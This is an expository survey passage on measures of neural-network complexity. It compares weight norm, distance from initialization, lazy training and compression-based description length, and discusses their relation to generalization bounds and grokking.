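In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks must reach a particular weight norm to generalize. When they trained networks on modular addition without constraining the norm, test accuracy jumped at nearly the same norm regardless of the share of data used for training, between 54.8 and 56.4 for addition modulo 59. They then held the norm fixed at values from 15% below to 15% above this point. The networks generalized at every value, so no particular norm was necessary, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they needed. The norm at which unconstrained networks generalized also depended on the weight decay, ranging from about 49 with strong decay to 63 with weak decay.

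In other experiments, the norm rises while the network learns to generalize, as it did in the small transformer whose effective degree fell during grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, describe more cases and explain why weight decay often seems necessary. They argue that after a network fits its training data, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up the logits, which leaves all predictions the same. They call this naïve loss minimization. In their networks, updates to the output layer aligned closely with the direction that scales up the logits (cosine similarity up to 0.9).

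On a computer, this growth eventually stops the network from learning. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding e^(−17), about 4 × 10⁻⁸, to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the correct logit leads all others by somewhat more than 17, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct class are both exactly zero. In a three-layer homogeneous network where the correct logit leads by 1, multiplying all the weights by 2.6 is enough to raise the lead to 17. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) calls this kind of collapse absorption and distinguishes it from underflow.

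Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. On datasets of intermediate size, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped when softmax collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic. They then tried two remedies:

- **StableMax** replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, so small terms no longer disappear. Networks then generalized after a delay without any weight decay, while their norms rose substantially.
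- **⊥Grad** removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. Networks then generalized without the usual delay. With SGD, a transformer learning subtraction reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps.

The StableMax result shows that grokking does not require a falling norm. The ⊥Grad result suggests that much of the delay in generalization comes from steps that mainly scale the network. Weight decay opposes those steps by pulling the weights back along the same direction, so the norm can fall during grokking without making the function simpler.

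Truong and colleagues' findings fit this explanation, since the norm controlled the delay in networks where it also set the scale of the outputs. They found that layer normalization, which standardizes a layer's activations for each example, weakens this link. In the transformer with layer normalization, the total norm at the jump was no longer nearly constant. Only the norm of the final matrix, which still sets the scale of the logits, remained nearly constant.

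## Is distance from initialization a better measure than size?

Distance from initialization is better than the weight norm for comparing networks of different widths, because it leaves out the random starting weights that make up most of a wide network's norm. When the weights barely move during training, it also equals a measure of how much the function itself changed. When they move more, the distance can change while the function stays the same, and it tends to grow with the amount of training data even as predictions improve.

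### Why subtract the starting weights?

A hidden layer of H units that receives input from another layer of H units has H² weights. A common initialization gives each weight a variance of about 1/H, so the sum of squared weights is about H and the norm is about √H. This is 32 for a layer of 1,024 units and 64 for one of 4,096. If training moves the weights of the smaller layer by a distance of 3, perpendicular to the initial weight vector, the norm rises only from 32 to 32.1.

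Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Generalization in Deep Networks* that a norm that ignores the starting weights may not explain generalization. An untrained network's weights don't depend on the training data, so its training and test errors differ only by chance, whatever its width. But the product of its layers' squared norms, which some generalization bounds use, grows as H^(d−2) in a network of d layers and width H. With five layers, doubling the width multiplies this product by eight.

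They trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they used the cross-entropy loss, under which weights can grow indefinitely, they stopped training once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the networks got wider, the distance from initialization stayed about the same or fell, apart from a slight rise in some very wide networks. Replacing correct labels with random ones, which networks have to memorize, increased the distance, especially for larger training sets.

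*Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 units. On CIFAR-10, 128 units were enough to fit the training data, but wider networks still had lower test error. As width increased, the norm of the hidden layer's weights fell and then rose, while their distance from initialization fell. A unit's trained weights were almost perpendicular to its starting weights in small networks but pointed in almost the same direction in large ones. The output layer's norm was close to its distance from initialization, so its starting weights mattered little.

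Neyshabur and colleagues used these observations to derive a bound on the test error. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the inputs, the part that depends on the weights is

‖V‖ · (‖U − U₀‖ + s₀) / (γ√n),

where U and V are the hidden and output weights, U₀ is the starting value of U, s₀ is the largest singular value of U₀, γ is the margin and n is the number of training examples. A further term grows with the square root of the width but was small in their experiments. Of the norm-based bounds they compared, only this one kept falling as the networks grew to about 100 million parameters. Its values were still far too large to guarantee anything about the test error.

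### Distance grows with the training set

A useful measure of complexity should also explain why more data help. Nagarajan and Kolter noticed in their first paper that distance grows with the number of training examples, n, roughly as n^0.25 to n^0.4. They studied the consequences in a second paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

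| Quantity | Growth rate | With 16 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialization | At least n^0.4 | 3 times as large |
| Product of the layers' largest singular values | n | 16 times as large |
| Two published generalization bounds | At least n^0.68 | 6.6 times as large |
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | 3.3 times smaller |

The bounds therefore worsened as the networks improved, though the problem was less severe with larger batches. Unlimited growth under cross-entropy cannot fully explain the worsening, because distance from initialization also grew with training set size under squared-error loss.

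Nagarajan and Kolter use a linear classifier to show how weights can move far from initialization with little effect on predictions. Each input has a few informative entries and a very large number that contain only noise. The weights start at zero, and one training step sets them to the sum of all n inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. In their setting, the weights on the informative entries end up with length 2√n and those on the noise entries with length about √(32n), so the noise weights account for about eight-ninths of the squared distance from initialization. The noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training inputs, so the noise weights have little effect on the new input's prediction and the classifier still generalizes.

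The same example limits what any better norm could achieve. On a training input, the informative entries contribute 4 to the output in the correct direction and the noisy ones contribute about 32. Reversing the noise in every training input while keeping the labels makes the classifier get every input wrong, although the reversed dataset was as likely to occur as the original. Most bounds of this kind rely on uniform convergence, which requires training and test errors to be close for every classifier in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that such a bound is nearly useless in this example, even if the set contains only classifiers that training produces with low test error. They conjecture that deep networks also combine a simple function with small fluctuations specific to the training data.

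Bounds for networks with one hidden layer have improved since then. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the product ‖V‖ · ‖U − U₀‖ with a path norm of the movement. For a network with one output, this is

κ = Σ |v_j| · ‖u_j − u_j⁰‖, summed over the hidden units j,

where u_j and u_j⁰ are the trained and starting weights into unit j, and v_j is its outgoing weight. A unit adds to κ only if it has moved and also affects the output. If just one of m units has moved and every outgoing weight is 1/√m, κ is smaller than the product of norms by a factor of √m.

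Lei and Xie tested their bound on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 13,007 training images, and on telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and more than 200 million weights. The test loss can be at most 1, and theirs was the only bound in the comparison that stayed below 1 in every setting. This is an improvement, but a bound only slightly below 1 would guarantee very little, since guessing is right half the time in a two-class task. The experiments varied the width but not the amount of data, so they do not test whether the bound falls as the training set grows.

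### When distance measures the function

Sometimes a network fits its training data while its weights hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. Over such a short distance, the output is almost linear in the weights:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x)·Δ,

where θ₀ is the starting weights, Δ is the change in the weights, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. The output can still be a nonlinear function of x.

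We can then calculate the shortest distance that the weights have to move to fit n training examples:

1. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(x) at the training inputs, and let r be the list of initial residuals, meaning the correct answers minus the starting outputs. The network fits the data if JΔ = r.
2. With more weights than examples, many choices of Δ satisfy this equation. Any part of Δ that is perpendicular to all the rows of J adds length without helping to fit the data, so the shortest solution has the form Δ = Jᵀa for some vector a.
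3. Substituting this into the equation gives Ka = r, where K = JJᵀ is the tangent-kernel matrix. Its entry for two training inputs is the inner product of their gradients. If K has an inverse, a = K⁻¹r.
4. The squared distance is therefore ‖Δ‖² = aᵀJJᵀa = rᵀK⁻¹r.

Gradient descent on the squared error finds this shortest solution. Each step is a linear combination of the rows of J, so Δ never gains a component perpendicular to those rows.

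The distance is also a norm of the change in the function. Let g(x) = ∇f(x)·Δ be that change. Its kernel norm, a representation cost for the linearized network, is the length of the shortest weight change that produces g on every input. Any such weight change also fits the training data, so it cannot be shorter than the solution above. The distance therefore equals the kernel norm of g, and the parameter-space and function-space measures agree.

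Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, describe the result of training as the function closest to the starting function, in the kernel norm, among those that fit the data. If the starting function is complicated, a network that never moves has distance zero but still computes a complicated function. The distance describes the final function only if the network's output starts at zero. Pairing each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite outgoing weight makes the starting output zero.

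### True labels and random labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, apply this formula to very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, training only the hidden weights. As the width grows, the entries of K approach a fixed formula. For inputs x and x′ of length 1, separated by an angle φ in radians, it is

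K(x, x′) = (x·x′)(π − φ) / 2π.

Suppose two training inputs are 26 degrees apart. The diagonal entries of K are 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.385. If the network starts at zero and both labels are 1, the weights have to move a distance of 1.5. If one label is 1 and the other is −1, they have to move 4.2, because the function has to change quickly between two similar inputs.

In general, if K has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ, the squared distance is the sum of (vᵢ·r)²/λᵢ. Labels that line up with the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues therefore require less movement than labels that depend on those with small eigenvalues.

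Arora and colleagues start the network with outputs close to zero, so r is approximately the list of labels y. They prove that the average test loss is then at most about

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y / n),

for a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output. The width of the network does not appear in this expression, and one can compute it before training.

To test the bound, they used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR and randomized varying shares of the labels. The bound rose with the share of random labels and closely followed the trend in test error. True labels lined up with the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This also explains why networks took longer to fit random labels, since gradient descent learns slowly along directions with small eigenvalues.

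The required distance doesn't always grow with the training set. If the labels are y = (β·x)^p for a fixed vector β, with p equal to 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues prove that √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 3p‖β‖^p for any number n of examples. With ‖β‖ = 1, this limit is 3 for a linear function and 30 for a polynomial of degree 10. The bound on the test loss then falls as 1/√n, unlike the bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter measured.

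These guarantees apply only to extremely wide networks. The theorem on training speed requires a width at least on the order of n⁷, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is on the order of 10²¹ units. The bound also depends only on the training data and the type of network, so it is the same for any two trained networks of this type that fit the same data.

### Changing the scale of the output

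Suppose the starting output is zero and we multiply the network's output by a constant α. Every gradient in J grows by a factor of α, so K grows by α² and the required distance √(rᵀK⁻¹r) shrinks by a factor of α. The linearized network still learns the same function, because α cancels out of its predictions. With α = 100, the weights move 1% as far as they do with α = 1.

Chizat and colleagues prove that the original, nonlinear network behaves this way when α is large. The distance its parameters move shrinks in proportion to 1/α, and the difference between its outputs and those of the linearized network shrinks at least as fast. With less movement, the gradients change less, so multiplying the output by a large constant makes training lazy. In practice, one subtracts the starting output and divides the learning rate by α² so that early training runs at the same speed for every α (*Grokking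 as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, 2023).

The kernel norm shrinks by the same factor as the distance, because the kernel has changed, so the two still agree. But neither allows a fair comparison between networks whose outputs have different scales.

Width can have a similar effect. In a common setup that trains both layers, the tangent kernel includes a term for each hidden unit's outgoing weight, so it grows in proportion to the number of units. The lazy formula then predicts that the distance needed to learn a given function falls as one over the square root of the width. The distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured may therefore have fallen partly because the change was spread over more weights, and not because the learned function was simpler.

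Less movement doesn't imply better generalization either. Chizat and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate one with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. Larger starting weights made training lazier and increased the test error, which levelled off at the error of the linearized network. Convolutional image classifiers also got worse as training became lazier, and ended up no better than some classical linear methods.

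Large language models appear to be far from the lazy regime. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that both the weights and the internal activations move far from their starting values during pretraining, and treats this as evidence against a lazy-regime explanation.

### The same function at a different distance

Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its function unchanged but can greatly increase its distance from initialization. Suppose training moves the incoming weights of the 1,024-unit layer described above by a distance of 1. If we then move every unit to a new position, along with its outgoing weights, the distance rises from 1 to about 45, because each unit's weights are now compared with the starting weights of an unrelated unit.

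Rescaling also changes the distance from initialization, even when it is measured with Lei and Xie's path norm, κ. A unit whose weights are still at their initial values adds nothing to κ. If we double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight, the network computes the same function, but the unit now adds half the product of its original incoming and outgoing norms.

Nagarajan and Kolter cite an argument by Dziugaite and Roy that measuring from the starting weights accounts for such symmetries. Equivalent weight settings are far apart, and training tends to reach one near its starting point. This is a good reason to use distance for networks taken directly from training, if nobody reorders or rescales the units afterwards. One could turn distance into a measure of the function by taking the smallest distance over all settings that compute it, but the result would still depend on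 the random starting weights.

### How the starting scale changes the penalty

Outside the lazy regime, the size of the starting weights can affect which function training finds. Woodworth and colleagues work this out exactly for a diagonal linear network with two weights per input:

f(x) = Σ (pᵢ² − qᵢ²)·xᵢ = β·x.

All the weights pᵢ and qᵢ start at the same value α, so β starts at zero. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if gradient flow on the squared error fits the training data, it finds the β that minimizes

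Q_α(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, and for large z it grows roughly as |z|·log|z|. When α is large, training therefore minimizes the sum of squared coefficients (the L2 penalty). As α approaches zero, training minimizes the sum of their absolute values (the L1 penalty), which favours solutions with many zero coefficients.

The next table uses the single training input x = (1, 2) again, now with a target of 1. The last column is the distance the lazy formula predicts.

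| Starting weight α | Learned β | Distance moved | Lazy prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.200, 0.400) | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.70 | 16 |

As α falls from 10 to 1, the distance rises tenfold but the function hardly changes. For smaller α, the lazy formula becomes inaccurate and the function moves towards (0, 0.5), the solution with the smallest L1 penalty.

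In both limits, training finds the solution nearest to its starting weights, but this distance corresponds to a different function-space measure in each. When α is large, the squared distance needed to reach β is the sum of βᵢ² divided by 8α². When α is close to zero, the squared distance is about the sum of |βᵢ|, which is the smallest sum of squared weights that gives β.

Whether the L1 or L2 penalty is better depends on the task. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs but only five affect the answer. The number of examples needed to generalize well is proportional to 5 × log 1,000, or about 35, with the L1 penalty, and to 1,000 with the L2 penalty. To generalize well from few examples, the network therefore needs very small starting weights, which take it out of the lazy regime. Woodworth and colleagues find that starting weights of a moderately large scale α bring the network close to the L2 solution,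 but getting close to the L1 solution can require an exponentially small α. Networks in practice may therefore often be between the two.

Other properties of the starting weights also matter. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that in diagonal networks, a width of k has the same effect as multiplying the starting scale by √k. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) considers networks in which each input passes through two weights, u and v, and shows that the transition between the two penalties depends on the starting value of u² + v². Rescaling the units before training changes this sum without changing the starting function, so it can change which function the network learns.

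## Does a network that compresses well compute a simple function?

A network that compresses well computes a simple function, if "simple" means that a short program computes the function. A short encoding of the weights, plus a program that decodes them and runs the network, is a program for the function. The converse is false, because a network's weights can be incompressible by every practical method even though a very short program computes the same function.

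### Why compressed size is an upper bound

Suppose an encoding scheme stores a network's architecture and weights θ in C(θ) bits. One program can decode any such file and run the network on a given input, and its length c does not depend on the network. Attaching the file to this program gives a complete description of the function, so

K(f_θ) ≤ C(θ) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Musat uses an inequality of this kind, with a list of the nonzero weights as the encoding, in one half of the theorem that links weight norm to program length. The constant is negligible for a language model, but a decoder is far longer than a program that computes the ramp or the bump directly.

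Most compression methods change the weights slightly, so the compressed network computes a different function g, and the inequality applies to g. Adding a list of corrections recovers the original network's labels on a fixed set of inputs, but doesn't correct g on any others. If the two networks disagree on 100 of 10,000 images in ten classes, the list takes about 800 bits for the positions and 320 for the labels.

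### Simple functions with incompressible weights

Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden ReLU units and one output. If its million incoming weights are random 32-bit numbers and its outgoing weights are all zero, it computes the zero function. But a lossless compressor still needs about 32 million bits to store the weights, because random bits almost never have a much shorter description.

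A method that removes units with zero outgoing weights would solve this case, but the zero function can be harder to detect. Suppose 500 units have random incoming and outgoing weights. The other 500 are copies of them in a different order, each rescaled by a random factor and with the sign of its outgoing weight reversed. In exact arithmetic the two halves cancel on every input, although no weight is zero and no two units have the same weights. Rounding the weights or pruning the small ones would make the output nonzero.

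The opposite failure occurs when the weights have a short description that the compressor misses. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator produces every weight from a 64-bit seed. The seed, generator and architecture determine the function exactly and might fit in a few thousand bits. But pruning and quantization treat these weights like truly random ones and cannot shrink them much without changing the function.

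*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a less artificial case. One can build a program into the fully connected layers of a transformer, but the number of weights grows with the square of the program's length. The weight matrices are highly structured, yet their rank grows in proportion to the program's length, so replacing each matrix with a product of two thin ones does not compress them well. No compressor can find every such structure, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

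### How hard is it to find a smaller equivalent network?

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, answers this for tanh networks with one hidden layer. With one input, each hidden unit contributes a·tanh(bx + c) to the output. By Sussmann's theorem, a smaller network can compute the same function only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- a unit has a = 0, so it contributes nothing;
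- a unit has b = 0, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias can absorb;
- two units have the same b and c, so they can merge;
- two units have opposite b and c, so they can merge after a sign flip.

An algorithm can find all such redundancy in time proportional to h log h, where h is the number of units. It sorts the units by b and c, merges the matching ones and deletes those that contribute nothing.

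Trained units rarely match exactly, so it is more practical to ask whether a small change to the weights would make them match. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank as the smallest number of units needed to compute the same function as some network whose weights each differ from the original by at most ε. Deciding whether this number is at most r is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

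The proof treats each unit's incoming weight and bias as a point in the plane. Several units can merge if a square of side 2ε covers their points, and covering a set of points with as few squares as possible is known to be hard. A greedy method gives an upper bound, but the bound depends on the order in which the method takes the units. Suppose three units have the same bias, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with ε = 0.1. The method puts all three in one group if it starts from 1.0, but forms two groups if it starts from 0.9.

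This is a worst-case result, and Farrugia-Roberts notes that many NP-complete problems are easy on typical instances. The greedy bound is also useful whenever it is low, because it proves that a smaller network lies nearby. A high bound proves little, since even if the proximate rank were high, a small network with quite different weights could still compute nearly the same function.

### Four ways to encode a network

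The minimum description length principle compares models by the total number of bits needed to send the model and then send the data using the model. For a classifier, the sender and receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. Sending each of MNIST's 60,000 training labels directly takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, or 199,000 bits in total. If both have a network that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes only log₂(1/p) bits. The labels then take as many bits as the network's total training loss, but the sender must also send the network.

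The first option is to **prune and quantize** the weights:

1. Delete the smallest weights and retrain the rest.
2. Round each remaining weight to one of a few shared values.
3. Store the positions and values of the remaining weights.

If 100,000 of a million weights remain and share 16 values, the values take 400,000 bits and the positions about 469,000. Together they take 37 times fewer bits than storing all million weights at 32 bits each, but still several times more than sending the labels directly.

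**Random-subspace training** limits the length of the network's description before training begins. A shared seed generates the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix W with k columns. Training adjusts only a list φ of k numbers, and the network's weights are θ₀ + Wφ. The sender transmits φ, which together with the seed determines all the weights. The weights still look as random as those in the seed example, and pruning would not compress them well.

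A **noisy-weight code** stores each weight only as precisely as the task requires. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α for the weights, and training finds a distribution β that fits the data. The sender draws the weights from β, using the bits of another useful message as the source of randomness. Once the receiver has the labels, it can repeat the training, work out β and recover that message. In this "bits-back" argument, subtracting the recovered bits leaves a net code length of KL(β‖α) for the weights, where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from α.

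For example, if α has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 under β takes 2.8 bits, and one with the same mean and standard deviation 0.01 takes 6.1. If the data don't constrain a weight at all, β can equal α and the weight needs no bits. This code can therefore use no bits for the million random weights that feed into units whose outgoing weights are zero, but a lossless compressor has to store those random weights.

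A **prequential code** never sends the weights:

1. Send the first block of labels directly.
2. Let both sides train the same network on all the labels sent so far, with the same random seed.
3. Use that network's predictions to encode the next block.
4. Repeat until the receiver has every label.

Early blocks take many bits to encode because the network has seen few examples. By the end, the receiver can train on the full dataset and obtain exactly the sender's final network.

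### Different codes on the same labels

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared these codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Lengths are in thousands of bits, and percentages are test accuracies.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sent directly | 199 (10%) | 166 (10%) |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 (98.4%) | over 428,000 (92.9%) |
| Pruned or quantized weights | over 400 (98.4%) | over 14,000 (93.3%) |
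| Random subspace | over 9.28 (90%) | over 92.8 (70%) |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 (98.2%) | 89.0 (66.5%) |
| Prequential | 4.10 (99.5%) | 45.3 (93.3%) |

The entries marked "over" omit the bits needed to encode the labels given the network. The rows also use different networks, since Blier and Ollivier took some results from earlier papers and otherwise chose the network with the shortest code. Even so, one CIFAR-10 network has a description length of more than 14 million bits under one code, while another with the same 93.3% accuracy has a description length of 45,300 bits under a different code. Someone who knew only the larger number would conclude that the network had memorized its data.

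Blier and Ollivier were surprised that the prequential code was far shorter than the noisy-weight code, because the noisy-weight method trains the network specifically to minimize its code length. They suggest that the optimization may be imperfect, or that independent Gaussian noise on each weight may describe the true posterior poorly.

The receiver needs the training images to reconstruct the network from the prequential code, so 4,100 bits plus the length of the training program bound only the function's complexity given those images. A program that had to contain the images would be much longer.

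A long code sometimes reflects a complex function, as it does when a network memorizes random labels. A counting argument proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ), no code can shorten n random labels by more than δ + 1 bits. A network that memorizes random labels for all of MNIST therefore computes a function that takes nearly 199,000 bits to describe, even given the images. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random labels with the noisy-weight objective, the description length of its weights fell to zero and it learned nothing.

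### Does the cost of learning measure the model?

The prequential code length combines the bits for the network with the bits for the labels. A common way to separate them is to subtract the final network's training loss, in bits, from the prequential length. The difference is the regret, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) depicts as the area under the loss curve above its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and calls it convenient but not rigorous.

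Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give conditions under which it is rigorous. They prove that, if training is deterministic, the average regret is at least H(θ | X), the average number of bits needed to specify the trained weights to someone who knows the inputs and how likely each set of weights is. Their main condition is that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as one could infer from the final weights alone. They cannot check this condition directly, and they expect it to fail if the network underfits or memorizes strongly.

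However, H(θ | X) can be small even when the network computes a complicated function. The inputs and labels determine the weights, so H(θ | X) cannot exceed the uncertainty in the labels once the inputs are known. If the inputs are photographs that each have one unambiguous label, H(θ | X) is zero however complicated the function is.

In experiments with 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of the information in the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that each prequential loss is effectively an estimate of test loss, because the network has not yet trained on those examples. Regret adds up these losses and subtracts the training loss, so it is close to a running total of generalization gaps, which makes the high correlation less surprising.

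Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error for deterministic training, but it excludes no test error rate. The bound includes a term for specifying which m of the m + n examples are for training. Let C(m+n, n) be the number of ways to choose the test set. With no training errors, the bound would rule out getting every test example wrong only if 1/C(m+n, n) were less than that same fraction multiplied by numbers below 1, which is impossible.

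### From compressed size to a bound on test error

A more direct argument gives useful bounds. For a single network chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on n training examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). To cover every network in a code fixed before seeing the data, allow each network with a C-bit description a share δ·2^(−C) of the total failure probability δ. The shares add up to at most δ if no codeword is the beginning of another. Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code satisfies

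test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For the 9,280-bit MNIST network and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.23, so if the network's training error is 10%, its test error is at most 33%. The square root is 0.80 for the 92,800-bit CIFAR-10 network. For a 400,000-bit MNIST network it exceeds 1, so the bound is useless.

Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang developed an early version for deep networks in 2018, relating a network's description length to how well its layers tolerate perturbations (*Bound to Disagree*, 2026). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first meaningful guarantees for networks of practical size by compressing them with standard engineering methods, but calls the bounds far from tight. It considers an ImageNet classifier with 10% training error and 30% test error, trained on 1.28 million images. If it were compressed to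 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size actually achieved, the formula above would guarantee a test error of at most 36%. At 300 KiB, the guaranteed limit would be 92%.

Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They trained networks in random subspaces, adapted the quantization to each network, and used a prior that favours short descriptions. They concluded that compression alone can explain many generalization properties. In 2024 they extended the approach to language models with SubLoRA, which combines random subspaces with low-rank updates to the weights.

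The best recent bounds for language models come from *Requential Coding* (2026), which compresses student models distilled with self-generated training data. For models trained on 2 billion tokens, its bounds improve with model size, as the true test loss does. The previous best bounds for models trained with a compute-efficient balance of size and data relied on rounding the weights to 4 bits. Even an idealized version of that method, in which rounding loses no accuracy, is competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

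A bound of this kind applies to the compressed network. Covering the original network requires an added term for the difference between the two, which *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) includes for a language model and its simplified stand-in.

### Do tight bounds explain generalization?

Zhang and Louis argue that Lotfi and colleagues' bound is tight for the wrong reasons. The bound is the compressed network's training error plus a penalty based on its description length, and Zhang and Louis object to both terms.

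The compressed network's training error is large, whereas the original network's may be near zero. As the number of training examples grows, the compressed network's training error rises until it is close to its test error. In their view, the bound measures the quality of the compression more than it explains why the original network generalizes.

The description length hardly changes as the training set grows, on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that it does not capture how the difficulty of learning changes with the amount of data. The bound is still valid, since its penalty divides the description length by the number of examples and so still shrinks. But a method that fixes the dimension of the subspace also largely fixes the description length, so a harder task raises the training error instead. The number of bits therefore reflects the chosen compression budget at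 least as much as the complexity of the learned function.

The requential results partly answer the broader doubt about compression bounds, because those bounds follow test loss as models grow. But the results come from varying model size with the data held fixed, so they don't address the objection that description length hardly changes with the amount of data.

### Compressibility and the local learning coefficient

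In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect description length to the local learning coefficient λ, the rate at which the low-loss region around a minimum shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. They divide the possible models into cells of nearly equal predictions and give shorter codewords to cells that fill more of parameter space. The message needed to send n examples this way is λ log n longer than it would be if the true distribution were known, apart from smaller terms.

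A less formal argument covers rounding. If each of d weights can have b bits, the grid cells are small enough to match the volume of the low-loss region when

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

For the two-weight network f(x) = awx, λ = ½, so with ε = 1/256 the formula gives 2 bits per weight, compared with 4 if the loss curved upwards in both directions. Ordinary rounding may need more bits than this because it uses the same spacing in every direction, and a square cell may not fit inside a long, thin region of equal volume.

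Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each training checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² of about 0.98), although the fits left out some checkpoints. Compression by low-rank factorization showed a looser relationship, which flattened late in training for the largest model.

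Both quantities also rise with training time, which could explain part of the correlation. A loss increase of 0.5 is also substantial, since it divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1.65. The estimates of λ are uncertain because they depend on sampling settings and the sampling method lacks a full theoretical guarantee for these networks. The experiment is good evidence that two measures on the weights agree, but λ can differ between weight settings that compute the same function, so agreement with λ does not make compressed size a measure of the function.

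### Codes that approach Kolmogorov complexity

Each code above exploits only certain regularities. Shaw and colleagues ask for a code in which every computable function has at least one weight setting whose description is at most a constant longer than K(f). Other settings for the same function may have long descriptions, so K(f) is compared with the function's shortest description, just as representation cost is the minimum over the settings that compute a function.

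They prove that transformers have codes that approach this ideal as the number of layers and the length of the context grow. In their construction, most of the weights form a fixed interpreter that simulates a Turing machine, a standard model of a general-purpose computer. The program is stored in the embeddings of extra tokens placed before the input. All layers share the same weights, so running more steps does not lengthen the description. With quantized weights and a prefix no longer than necessary, a program of |z| bits takes about |z| + log R bits to encode, where R is the available memory. Without quantization, shared layers and an adjustable prefix, the guaranteed length grows with the memory and the number of steps, even for a short program.

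They also designed a noisy-weight code that ordinary gradient methods can train, in which groups of weights cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A transformer with hand-built weights took 870 bits to describe and was correct on every test string longer than those in training. A transformer trained on the same objective from random weights took 2.8 million bits. It fitted all the training strings but was correct on only 60.4% of the longer ones.

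The two transformers agree on the training data but compute different functions, so they are not an example of one function with two description lengths. The simple solution scores much better on the objective, but training failed to find it. In a smaller experiment with a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the shared distribution of weights, which collapsed into a single broad cluster during training. The hand-built solution used several narrow clusters, which gave its weights a much shorter description.

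## Do the two kinds of measure rank trained networks in opposite orders?

Some parameter-space and function-space measures do rank trained networks in opposite orders. Cheng and colleagues computed weight measures and a function-space measure on the same pool of 152 image classifiers. Their results imply that the curvature of the training loss and the size of the network's outputs put more than half of all pairs of networks in opposite orders. The weight norm disagreed with output size less often, on 27% to 51% of pairs. The work on effective degree described earlier also computed both kinds of measure on the same networks, and found that a small transformer's weight norm rose while its effective degree fell.

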